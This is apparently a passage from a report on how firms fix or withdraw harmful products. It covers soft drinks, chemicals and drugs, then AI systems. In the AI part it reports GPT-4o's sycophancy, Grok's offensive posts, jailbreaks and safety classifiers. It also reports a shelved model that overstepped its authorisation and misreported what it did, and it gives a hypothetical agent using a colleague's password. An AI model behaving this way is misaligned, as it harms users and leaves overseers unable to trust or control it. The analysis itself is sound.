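Changing a soft drink is much easier than replacing a refrigerant. Sugar is one ingredient among several, and companies were already selling diet versions of many of their drinks. In March 2016 the British government announced a levy designed to make them cut sugar further. From April 2018, manufacturers and importers would pay 24p a litre on drinks with at least 8 g of sugar per 100 ml and 18p on those with 5 to 8 g. Drinks with less than 5 g would be exempt, as would pure fruit juice, drinks made mostly of milk, and the products of very small companies.

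A drinks company cannot expect to avoid such a charge for decades, as DuPont did with its PFOA penalties. In the payoff model, the chance of having to pay is close to 1.

The thresholds reward some recipe changes much more than others. The median drink in the top band had 10.6 g of sugar per 100 ml. Cutting that to 7.9 g would save its maker 6p a litre. Cutting it to 4.9 g would save the full 24p, about a tenth of the average shelf price in that band, and cutting it further would save nothing more.

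Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, measured how companies responded to the levy. Their main analysis used 209,637 observations of drinks on three supermarkets' websites, collected at 85 points between September 2015 and February 2019. They estimated what would have happened without the levy by extending the trend from before the announcement, and used exempt juices and milk drinks as a comparison.

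Before the levy was announced, 51.7% of the drinks subject to it had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. By February 2019 only 15.4% did, which was 33.8 percentage points below the earlier trend. Many drinks ended up with between 4.5 and 5 g, just under the threshold, as expected from the levy's design. The share of exempt drinks above 5 g also fell, by 7.9 percentage points relative to its own trend, so something besides the levy may explain part of the drop among drinks subject to it.

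Companies took most of the two years available to reformulate their drinks. Fifty days after the announcement, the share of sugary drinks had not measurably changed. It was 19.5 percentage points below trend fifty days before the levy began, and 30.7 points below fifty days after. Supermarkets had started earlier with their own brands. Before the announcement, 34.8% of own-brand drinks had more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml, compared with 57.9% of other brands' drinks, and sugar levels in own-brand drinks were already falling.

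Two other studies also found a shift towards drinks with less sugar. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages*, which looked only at carbonated drinks, found that 71% of products had at least 8 g of sugar in 2014 and 18% in 2018, though the later sample was more than twice as large. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* followed one supermarket until March 2020 and found that the share of drinks with less than 5 g of sugar was still rising slowly two years after the levy began.

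These studies count products on sale, so they don't show whether people bought the reformulated drinks. *Changes in soft drinks purchased by British households* used the shopping records of about 22,000 households. A year after the levy began, households were getting 42.6% less sugar from drinks in the top band than the earlier trend implied, and 87.8% less from drinks in the lower band. The total volume of soft drinks they bought had gone up, so reformulation doesn't seem to have driven customers away, which is one of the costs a company would fear most.

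Voluntary schemes have worked more slowly. Scarborough and colleagues cite an Austrian campaign that increased the number of drinks below its sugar target by 13% over seven years. A company that cuts sugar voluntarily risks losing customers to a rival whose drinks are sweeter. The levy did not remove that risk, but rivals had to pay it if they kept their drinks high in sugar.

### Replacements that shared the fault

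Reformulation can also replace one harm with another. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with related chemicals called HCFCs, which still contain chlorine. Some depleted far less ozone, and one had less than 2% of the ozone-depleting power of a common CFC. Congress still set limits on HCFCs in 1990, including an eventual ban on the most widely used one. Carmakers switched their air conditioners to another substitute, HFC-134a, which turned out to be a more potent greenhouse gas per unit than carbon dioxide.

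The standard example of regrettable substitution is bisphenol A (BPA), which manufacturers used in hard plastics, food can linings and till receipts. After studies linked BPA to effects on hormones, many manufacturers switched to bisphenol S or bisphenol F and advertised the products as "BPA-free". Laboratory studies have since found that these chemicals can affect hormones too. Their molecules are very similar to BPA, so they do much the same job and a factory needs few changes to use them, but they are also more likely to share BPA's faults. A firm looking for the cheapest substitute is therefore more likely to choose a regrettable one.

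Replacing CFCs worked better than replacing BPA, because the main CFC replacements did reduce the original harm. But in both cases, testing the new product only for the old problem would have been a poor guide to its safety.

### OxyContin and heroin

A safer replacement can also leave people no better off if they turn to something worse. This seems to have happened with OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. People who misused it often crushed the tablets to snort or inject the drug. In August 2010 Purdue introduced a version that was hard to crush, cut or dissolve. The *Protocol* for a later study of overdoses notes that abuse of the drug fell and then levelled off. In 2013 the FDA allowed Purdue to state on the label that it expected the new tablets to reduce snorting and injecting.

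In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in areas where people had had more access to heroin and opioids before the reformulation. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that each opioid death the reformulation prevented had been replaced by a heroin death.

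The timing is striking, but doctors were also under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* points out that this could have pushed people towards heroin as well, though it would not obviously produce a sudden change in one particular month. *Does Opioid Use Deterrence Increase Heroin Deaths?* compares states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare, so that changes affecting the whole country cancel out. It also reports a strong link in time between the new tablet and the rise in heroin deaths.

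The one-for-one figure is probably less certain than the switch itself. It also covers the early years, and largely leaves out people who might have started misusing OxyContin later but didn't because the tablets were harder to crush.

The number of people who abuse the reformulated tablet is therefore the wrong measure of success, though this doesn't mean that Purdue should have kept the old one. In a research brief, Evans and colleagues note that the FDA was encouraging companies to develop tablets that are harder to abuse, and that five states had passed laws requiring insurers to cover them. They warn that readily available substitutes can easily undo the benefits. The soft drinks levy carries less of this risk, because the substitutes for a less sweet drink are less dangerous than heroin.

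### When the harm is in the molecule

A medicine's side effects often come from the same molecule that treats the disease, so its maker can't remove the harmful part the way a drinks company can remove sugar, and may have to find a different drug.

*Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) studied what drug companies did after the FDA issued a public health advisory, a warning about a newly discovered danger in an approved drug. The data covered 607 listed companies between 2000 and 2016, and 54 of them received at least one of 175 advisories. These warnings are hard to predict. In 2017, for example, the FDA's safety office supported 7,446 reviews, and only 11 cases led to an advisory. The study compared companies in the year of an advisory and the three years after it with companies that had not recently received one.

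The affected companies' annual earnings fell by an amount equal to 17.8% of their total assets, and they became more likely to withdraw a product. Yet their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by an amount equal to 21.4% of total assets. That figure is high because many drug developers are small companies that own little and spend heavily on research. The average company in the sample spent 59% of its assets on R&D each year. The increase was equal to 4.2% of stock-market value.

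Most of the extra effort went into buying drugs that other companies had begun to develop. An advisory raised a company's chance of acquiring a drug project in a given year by 8.3 percentage points; the average chance across the whole sample was 6%. The companies tended to buy drugs that were for the same group of diseases as the damaged drug and in the later stages of testing. The companies did not start significantly more projects of their own.

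Krieger and colleagues attribute this to what the company still has after the warning. Its factories, sales staff and relationships with the doctors who treat the disease can't easily be used for anything else, so a replacement drug is worth more to it than to an outsider who would have to build these from scratch. The effect was stronger when the damaged drug had high sales or when the company had few promising drugs of its own, which fits this explanation.

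Competitors without an approved drug in the area, by contrast, started fewer projects there and abandoned more. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Krieger and colleagues also found that the total number of drugs in development in the affected area fell, and that companies financed their extra R&D by borrowing. So a warning can lead one company to look for a safer drug while leaving patients with fewer candidates overall. The study did not follow the purchased projects far enough to establish whether they became safer medicines.

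### Conditions that favour reformulation

Five conditions made it easier for the firms in these cases to change or replace a harmful product:

- **A known substitute.** Drinks companies already had low-sugar recipes, and drug companies could buy projects that were well into testing. DuPont's early candidates were too toxic or too costly, and it gave up on them until the outlook for regulation changed.
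- **A small share of the buyer's total cost.** A tenfold price increase is tolerable if it adds a few per cent to the price of a refrigerator. It would be much harder to sell to a buyer for whom the chemical was the main expense.
- **Time to retool.** The aerosol market collapsed before DuPont could offer an alternative. Drinks companies had two years' notice and made most of their changes near the end of it.
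- **An advantage over rivals in the new product.** DuPont had its chemists and its capital, while the drug companies had sales teams with nothing to sell.
- **A rule that binds rivals too.** Without one, a firm that accepts higher costs or a less popular product may lose its customers to a firm that doesn't.

The last condition probably mattered most for CFCs. In the early 1980s, CFCs were already a small part of a refrigerator's cost and DuPont had the skills to develop substitutes, but it stopped the research because nobody would have to buy them. It resumed serious work only when a worldwide limit on CFCs looked likely.

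A binding rule is not always necessary, though. Purdue changed OxyContin without one, and the drug companies looked for replacements even though the warnings applied only to particular drugs. Both stood to gain from a new product whatever their rivals did. Purdue gained a safety claim for its label, and the drug companies could put their existing staff and factories back to work. A rule matters more when the change makes a product more expensive or less attractive and the buyer gets nothing in return.

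## What it costs to change an AI system

A carmaker with faulty brakes has to pay mechanics to work on every car, while an AI developer can change a chatbot for all its customers overnight. In the payoff model, the one-off cost F is close to nothing for some changes to an AI system. But the lost profit q can easily be the larger cost, and cheap changes can't fix every fault.

A developer that wants to keep its product on sale has five main options, listed here roughly from cheapest to dearest.

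| Option | What it changes | Time or effort in a documented case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | The instructions the model receives | Less than a day | Unintended effects on other answers |
| Add a filter | The software around the model | Over 1,700 hours of testing | Computing for every message, and refusals of harmless requests |
| Restore an earlier version | Which model customers get | About 24 hours | The update's improvements |
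| Train the model further | Its parameters, usually slightly | 48–60 hours of automated trials | Possible damage to other abilities |
| Retrain on different data | All its parameters | Five days for a small model | A complete training run |

The order is only approximate. Restoring an earlier version is quicker than building a filter, for example, but it also undoes the update's improvements.

### Editing the instructions

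Changing the system prompt takes no training and almost no computation. It can alter a chatbot's behaviour quickly, without a full update, as Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025).

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made such a change to its chatbot Grok in July 2025, with bad results. Over the July 4 weekend it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X, Musk's social network, and invoked Hitler.

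xAI blamed a software update of July 7, which it said had accidentally brought old instructions back into use. According to the technology news site The Decoder, these led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off for a time. xAI then deleted the instructions, reorganised the code and published the new prompt, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The company called the instructions outdated, but they included the permission to be politically incorrect, which it had published only days earlier. It is therefore hard to tell how much of this was an accident.

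The repair took little work because the cause was a few sentences in the prompt that someone could find and delete, though a developer can easily put such sentences back. xAI removed the permission for politically incorrect statements from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder found that the prompt for the newer Grok 4 allowed them if Grok could support them well.

A prompt can also only partly override what the model learned in training. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of its instructions. According to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by July 11, especially on government and the economy. But Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

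Editing the prompt therefore works best on faults of tone and emphasis, where the model can already behave either way. It can't remove information the model has learned. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, it keeps that ability after its developer instructs it not to, and a user may find a way around the instruction. The prompt also applies to every conversation, so a sentence added to fix one problem can cause another elsewhere.

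### Adding a filter

A filter leaves the model unchanged, but the developer has to pay to check messages for as long as the product is on sale. The same is true of a monitor, which may alert staff instead of blocking a message.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its "constitutional classifiers", AI models that detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written set of rules called a constitution. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model they protect. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write that the extra computing and refusals limited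 how practical the system was, and they describe a version that needs much less computing.

The newer system works in two stages. While the model writes its answer, a "linear probe" does a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 20,000 times less arithmetic than even a small separate classifier. If the probe flags an exchange, the system sends it to a separate classifier and combines the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a flag leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal. It flagged about 5.5% of traffic.

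In a trial on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, this system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the previous classifier system. It probably adds less than 3.5% to the computing power needed to run the model. If the previous system used about as much as the 2025 version, the new one adds less than 1%. This rough estimate combines figures from the two papers.

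Some of the refused queries presumably deserved refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be below 0.05%. Even so, most refusals may be mistakes. If one message in 100,000 is a real attempt to get dangerous help (an invented figure), then out of a million messages the filter refuses 500, of which at most 10 are dangerous and at least 98% are harmless. That may be acceptable to stop someone building a weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a filter against rude jokes.

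The mistakes also probably affect some customers more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biologist may therefore get far more refusals than the average customer, and biologists are among the customers with the most to gain from a model that knows biology.

Filters work well for faults that show up in a recognisable message, such as a request for a poison recipe, but less well when each message looks innocent. Business Standard reports an example from Anthropic in which a user asks for help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually turns the conversation into a romance scam. To catch this, a filter has to process much more of the conversation, which takes more computing power. When Cunningham and colleagues first switched to a classifier that checked each answer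 together with the question, they needed 50% more computing power. They needed the two-stage design and other savings to bring this down again.

Much of the work of building a filter is testing it. People hired to break Anthropic's newest version spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. A firm that skipped this testing could release a filter much sooner but would have little idea whether it worked.

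### Restoring an earlier version

If an update causes a fault, the developer can go back to the previous model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

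According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

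Going back to an earlier version requires no new training. It also works before anyone understands the cause, which helped here because OpenAI had changed several things at once. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

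When OpenAI restored the old model, it also lost whatever the update had improved. A firm that waits longer can lose more, because it may have built further improvements on the faulty version. Restoring an old version can't fix a fault that was there from the start.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests of its behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the test and trial results, despite the testers' concerns.

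The company later called this the wrong decision. Restoring the old version was the first and easiest part of the repair. The company also planned to change its training methods and system prompts, and said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good.

### Further training

Further training usually means giving the model examples of better behaviour or rewarding it for better answers. It can change behaviour that a prompt would only partly suppress. Finding a method that works has traditionally taken a lot of researchers' time, because each idea needs a training run and tests.

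In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that AI systems could do much of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training).

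For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see each other's results. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, and a separate check disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

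The agents reduced all ten faults but eliminated none. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training closed. The results ranged from 26% to 96%, according to Anthropic. The best methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost at most $960 per fault, excluding the graphics chips for training. The study paid human researchers $150 an hour, so the same money would pay for little more than six hours of one researcher's time. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best methods beat all of theirs. However, the agents had an advantage because they could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans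 could not revise their ideas.

The models in the main experiment had between about 2 and 7 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial product. Chen and colleagues also ran a more realistic trial, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples in 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full training. This is impressive, but the early version had already received some relevant training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise its score on the same kind of test that produced the 65%, which probably inflated the result.

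Further training to fix one fault can do damage elsewhere, sometimes by worsening another fault. In the trial with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any change that did significant harm on one of the ten measures, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware that someone was testing it. These checks covered only the effects they had thought to measure. In the main experiment, a method could have weakened the model's ability to write programs without anyone noticing.

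The low cost also depends on having a quick and reliable test for the fault. The agents could make hundreds of attempts because each took little time to train and score. If a fault is new or very rare, there may be no test. If it appears only after an agent has worked on a task for days, each attempt is slow and expensive. There is a worse risk when work is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that the research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so a developer could be confident that it had made a model safe when it had not.

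### Retraining on different data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge in "pretraining", when it learns to predict an enormous collection of text. Later training mostly changes how the model uses this knowledge. A developer that wants a model not to know something can remove the relevant text before pretraining.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. They listed 6,178 suspicious terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory techniques. Their stricter filter discarded documents that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the pretraining text. In a more selective version, they ran some of the suspicious documents through a small classifier to decide which to keep.

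They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. On a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 53% to 40%, where guessing would give 25%. Without the questions that were easy to guess from the answers alone, accuracy fell from 43% to 35%. Filtering did not reduce the models' general abilities. The filtered models also resisted much longer retraining on the removed knowledge than models with other safeguards did. This is especially useful for open-weight models, because users can retrain them and the developer can't recall them.

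Even the more elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the arithmetic needed for training. But it occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, nearly a fifth of the chip time that training took, presumably because the chips were idle while much of the work ran on ordinary processors.

The cost is that low only if the developer filters the data before training the model. If it discovers the problem afterwards, it also has to pay for a new training run. One run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 chips, and the contract covering all their pretraining cost $476,000. Their models were small and not meant to compete with commercial ones. A leading developer would have to repeat a far larger run, then redo its later training and safety tests.

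Developers can change the data halfway through training, but this may work less well than changing it earlier. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when safer data entered training, and found advantages in starting at the beginning or a fifth of the way through.

Filtering training data more precisely could reduce the loss of useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest model they filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was 1/30. On multiple-choice tests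 in other subjects, including biology, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones.

The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for commercial use. But the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too small for Rathi and Radford to test dangerous capabilities. Many customers would also want a chatbot that knows some medicine, the subject they chose, so a developer could lose business by removing that knowledge. Similarly, virology that would help someone make a weapon may also help someone make a vaccine.

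The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for removing broad areas of knowledge than for changing narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found that removing toxic text did not reliably protect a model against later attempts to make it misbehave. They suggest that a model can learn to be rude without any particular document, whereas explaining a laboratory method requires precise facts that few documents contain. Even a filtered model can use dangerous facts that it finds through a search tool or gets from the user.

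Image generators have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models that produced unsafe images even though they were trained only on images a filter had judged safe. In a version of the experiment that used real photographs, the unsafe rate was 23.1%. The paper's explanation is that the models can combine elements of safe pictures into unsafe ones. If this is right, stricter filtering won't solve the problem.

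Developers' filtering in practice may be less targeted than the filtering in these experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) says the developer removed sexual material and sensitive personal data from its pretraining text and planned to add filters for individual harms later.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Retraining a large language model is expensive mainly because of its size, but retraining can be one of the cheapest ways to fix a small prediction model, as a well-known case from American health care shows.

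Hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores and they had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues described this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84% in tests.

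The algorithm was easy to fix because the fault lay in one design decision, the choice of what to predict. Patients' records already contained a better measure of need, and hospitals lost nothing they wanted from the product. But someone first had to find the cause in an algorithm that was doing what it was designed to do, which was to predict costs well.

OpenAI made a somewhat similar mistake with GPT-4o when it treated a user's thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer. This was harder to fix because, unlike a hospital with its records of who fell ill, OpenAI has no record of whether a conversation did someone good.

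### When software is expensive to fix

Some faults are expensive to fix because customers like them. In OpenAI's trial, users seemed to prefer the version that turned out to be too agreeable. Reversing the update took about a day, so F was small, but q included any business that the more flattering model would have attracted. Some medicines pose a similar problem because the same molecule causes both their benefits and their side effects. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a company close them or help a criminal break in, so training that skill away would also harm the legitimate customer.

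Other faults are expensive to fix because nobody knows what causes them. xAI could point to particular sentences in Grok's instructions, and Obermeyer and colleagues to the quantity the algorithm predicted. When unwanted behaviour comes from training, it may have no such specific cause. The developer has to change something, retrain, test the result and try again. Automated researchers make this cheaper, but only if a test can detect the fault.

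A third group of faults is hard to fix without making the model refuse harmless requests. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide will do well on a test that counts refusals, but it may fail someone in distress who needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 Anthropic advised developers to measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A developer that measures only harmful answers will overlook the unnecessary refusals its fix causes.

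Some fixes for an AI system cost far less than any available to a carmaker, but deeper changes can be expensive. If a chatbot will explain how to make a poison, a filter that blocks the answer and a new training run that removes the knowledge might each be enough to pass a repeat of the safety test. A firm that cares only about profit will then choose the filter because it costs less, even if retraining would protect people better against attacks that the test did not include.

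## Withdrawing a product, in whole or in part

If no repair is good enough, or none is ready in time, a firm can stop selling the product. In the payoff model, this costs the firm its whole profit R, which implies that firms will rarely withdraw profitable products, and will do so late. Merck withdrew Vioxx only after disputing the evidence for four years. But the chemical company 3M gave up an established line of chemicals before anyone had shown that they made people ill.

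### Merck and Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. It was supposed to be easier on the stomach than older drugs. To show this, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The patients on Vioxx had fewer serious stomach problems, but 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

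Merck accepted these numbers when they came out in 2000 but disputed what they meant. It argued that naproxen protects the heart, much as aspirin does, and that Vioxx was harmless. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show which drug caused the difference. Still, naproxen would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, far more than aspirin does. Merck added the heart data to Vioxx's label in 2002 and kept selling the drug. By 2003 Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion a year, or 11% of Merck's sales.

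The trial that ended the dispute tested whether Vioxx, Merck's arthritis drug, could stop growths in the colon from coming back. Merck gave about 2,600 patients either Vioxx or a placebo. In September 2004 the safety monitors recommended stopping the trial. Forty-six patients on Vioxx had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within about a week.

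A placebo can't protect anyone's heart, so Merck had lost its main argument. Merck said it could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a stronger warning, but that patients had other drugs to choose from. The FDA might well have allowed continued sales, since its advisers voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 that Vioxx could return to the market. But with that warning, Vioxx would have lost many prescriptions to competitors, and each new heart attack might have brought a lawsuit that was harder to defend. Merck was also selling a similar drug, Arcoxia, in Europe and hoped to sell it in the United States, though the FDA turned it down in 2007.

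Merck sold Vioxx for four years after the VIGOR trial. It later paid $4.85 billion, about two years of Vioxx sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the delay was profitable, because sales are not profit and Merck had other legal costs, but it suggests that the delay was less disastrous for Merck than for some of its patients.

### 3M gave up what DuPont kept

3M made a chemical called PFOS, which it used in Scotchgard fabric protector, food packaging and fire-fighting foam. In the late 1990s its scientists found PFOS in samples from blood banks across the United States, so people who had never been near a 3M factory were carrying it. In animal tests, many pups born to exposed rats died. 3M gave its data to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and in May 2000 it announced that it would stop making PFOS and closely related chemicals.

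One of these related chemicals was PFOA, which DuPont bought from 3M to make Teflon. DuPont responded by building its own PFOA plant in North Carolina, which started up in 2002.

3M had much less to lose than DuPont. The chemicals brought 3M about $320 million a year, or 2% of its sales, and it soon relaunched Scotchgard with a related chemical that leaves the body faster. DuPont sold little or no PFOA, but needed it to make the profitable plastics that the company had refused to put at risk in 1984. It had no good substitute.

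3M and DuPont also differed in how likely they were to be held to account. 3M was the main maker of PFOS and had already told the regulator about the blood samples, while DuPont had kept much of what it knew about PFOA to itself. EPA officials later said they had pressed 3M to act, which makes its "voluntary" exit look less voluntary. 3M contested the finding even as it withdrew its products, maintaining that they were safe.

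But the amount at stake doesn't fully explain these withdrawals, because Merck gave up a much larger share of its sales than 3M did. Merck had results from a placebo-controlled trial of its own drug, whereas the evidence on PFOS in 2000 came mostly from animals and blood samples. A firm with a lot to lose may withdraw a product only when it can no longer dispute the evidence, while weaker evidence may be enough when little is at stake.

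3M's exit also left DuPont's customers with as much PFOA as before. DuPont agreed to stop using PFOA only in 2006, when the EPA persuaded eight companies to work towards eliminating it by 2015, so that none would be put at a disadvantage to the others. DuPont switched to a substitute called GenX. In 2017, residents of Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water.

### Degrees of withdrawal for AI

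An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw part of a product more precisely than Merck could. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams set out the options in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), which adapts incident-response plans from cybersecurity. A developer could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down.

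O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a plan with four stages: prepare, monitor and analyse, carry out the correction, then recover and follow up. Preparation matters because a business that has built a product on a model may suffer badly when it loses access to the model. They therefore advised developers to keep control of access and to agree with customers in advance that it could end.

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act uses "recall" more broadly than most product law does, to cover disabling an AI system as well as returning it.

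*Deployment Corrections* dealt with models already in use. Since then, developers have also cancelled models before release and stopped training new ones.

| Degree | What stops | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel a release | Customers never get the model | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
| Limit access | Use by most people, or by a risky group | GPT-6 Astra's first days on sale |
| Remove a feature | One function of the product | Google's Gemini, pictures of people, 2024 |
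| Suspend a model | All use, for a time | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, about 18 days in 2026 |
| Retire a model | All use of it in a product, for good | GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 |
| Pause training | Work on future models | OpenAI, summer and autumn 2026 |

Some withdrawals are close to reformulation. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people, after it had drawn Black soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google kept the rest of the chatbot running, and in August it used a new image model to bring the feature back for paying customers.

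Limiting access leaves the product unchanged for people who can still use it. This works best when the danger depends on who is using the model. The chatbot company Character.AI, for instance, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in 2025. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers first and to other paying customers later, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Limiting access helps much less if the model oversteps its instructions, because it may do so for vetted customers too.

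### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as a model that stayed within its instructions. It called the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credited changes to training, from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in later stages. In one test, based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave a model a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether it went beyond what it was authorised to do. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that, without extra safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

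OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. On September 28 the company announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in two areas, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The first was staying within scope and authorisation. In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission. It could also use outside tools or services when this might be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

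The second fault was that the model sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, writes that the model showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. The two faults make each other worse, since a user who gets a false report is less likely to notice that the model has overstepped. None of these articles gives failure rates, so readers can't tell whether the model had become slightly or much worse.

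GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when it meets an obstacle.

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a spreadsheet and the file is locked. A lazy agent stops there, while a persistent one might look for another copy that it is allowed to edit, or find a colleague's password and use it. Training that rewards only the finished spreadsheet rewards both workarounds, but if training punishes every unusual step, the agent may also stop looking for the permitted copy. The agent could ask the user, but people give agents work to avoid supervising it, and someone who gets twenty requests for permission may approve the last few without reading them.

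So the fault was partly a by-product of something customers wanted, as with the flattery in GPT-4o. This increases q, the profit lost from a simple fix, because a more cautious model would also finish fewer tasks.

Cancelling the release cost OpenAI fairly little by comparison. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have brought in, and nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra. Merck had no such product to fall back on in its largest market. OpenAI also had more reason than usual to avoid another scandal, since it had disclosed a new incident with one of its agents three days earlier. It is hard to tell how much that influenced the decision compared with the test results.

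### A test result that belonged to another model

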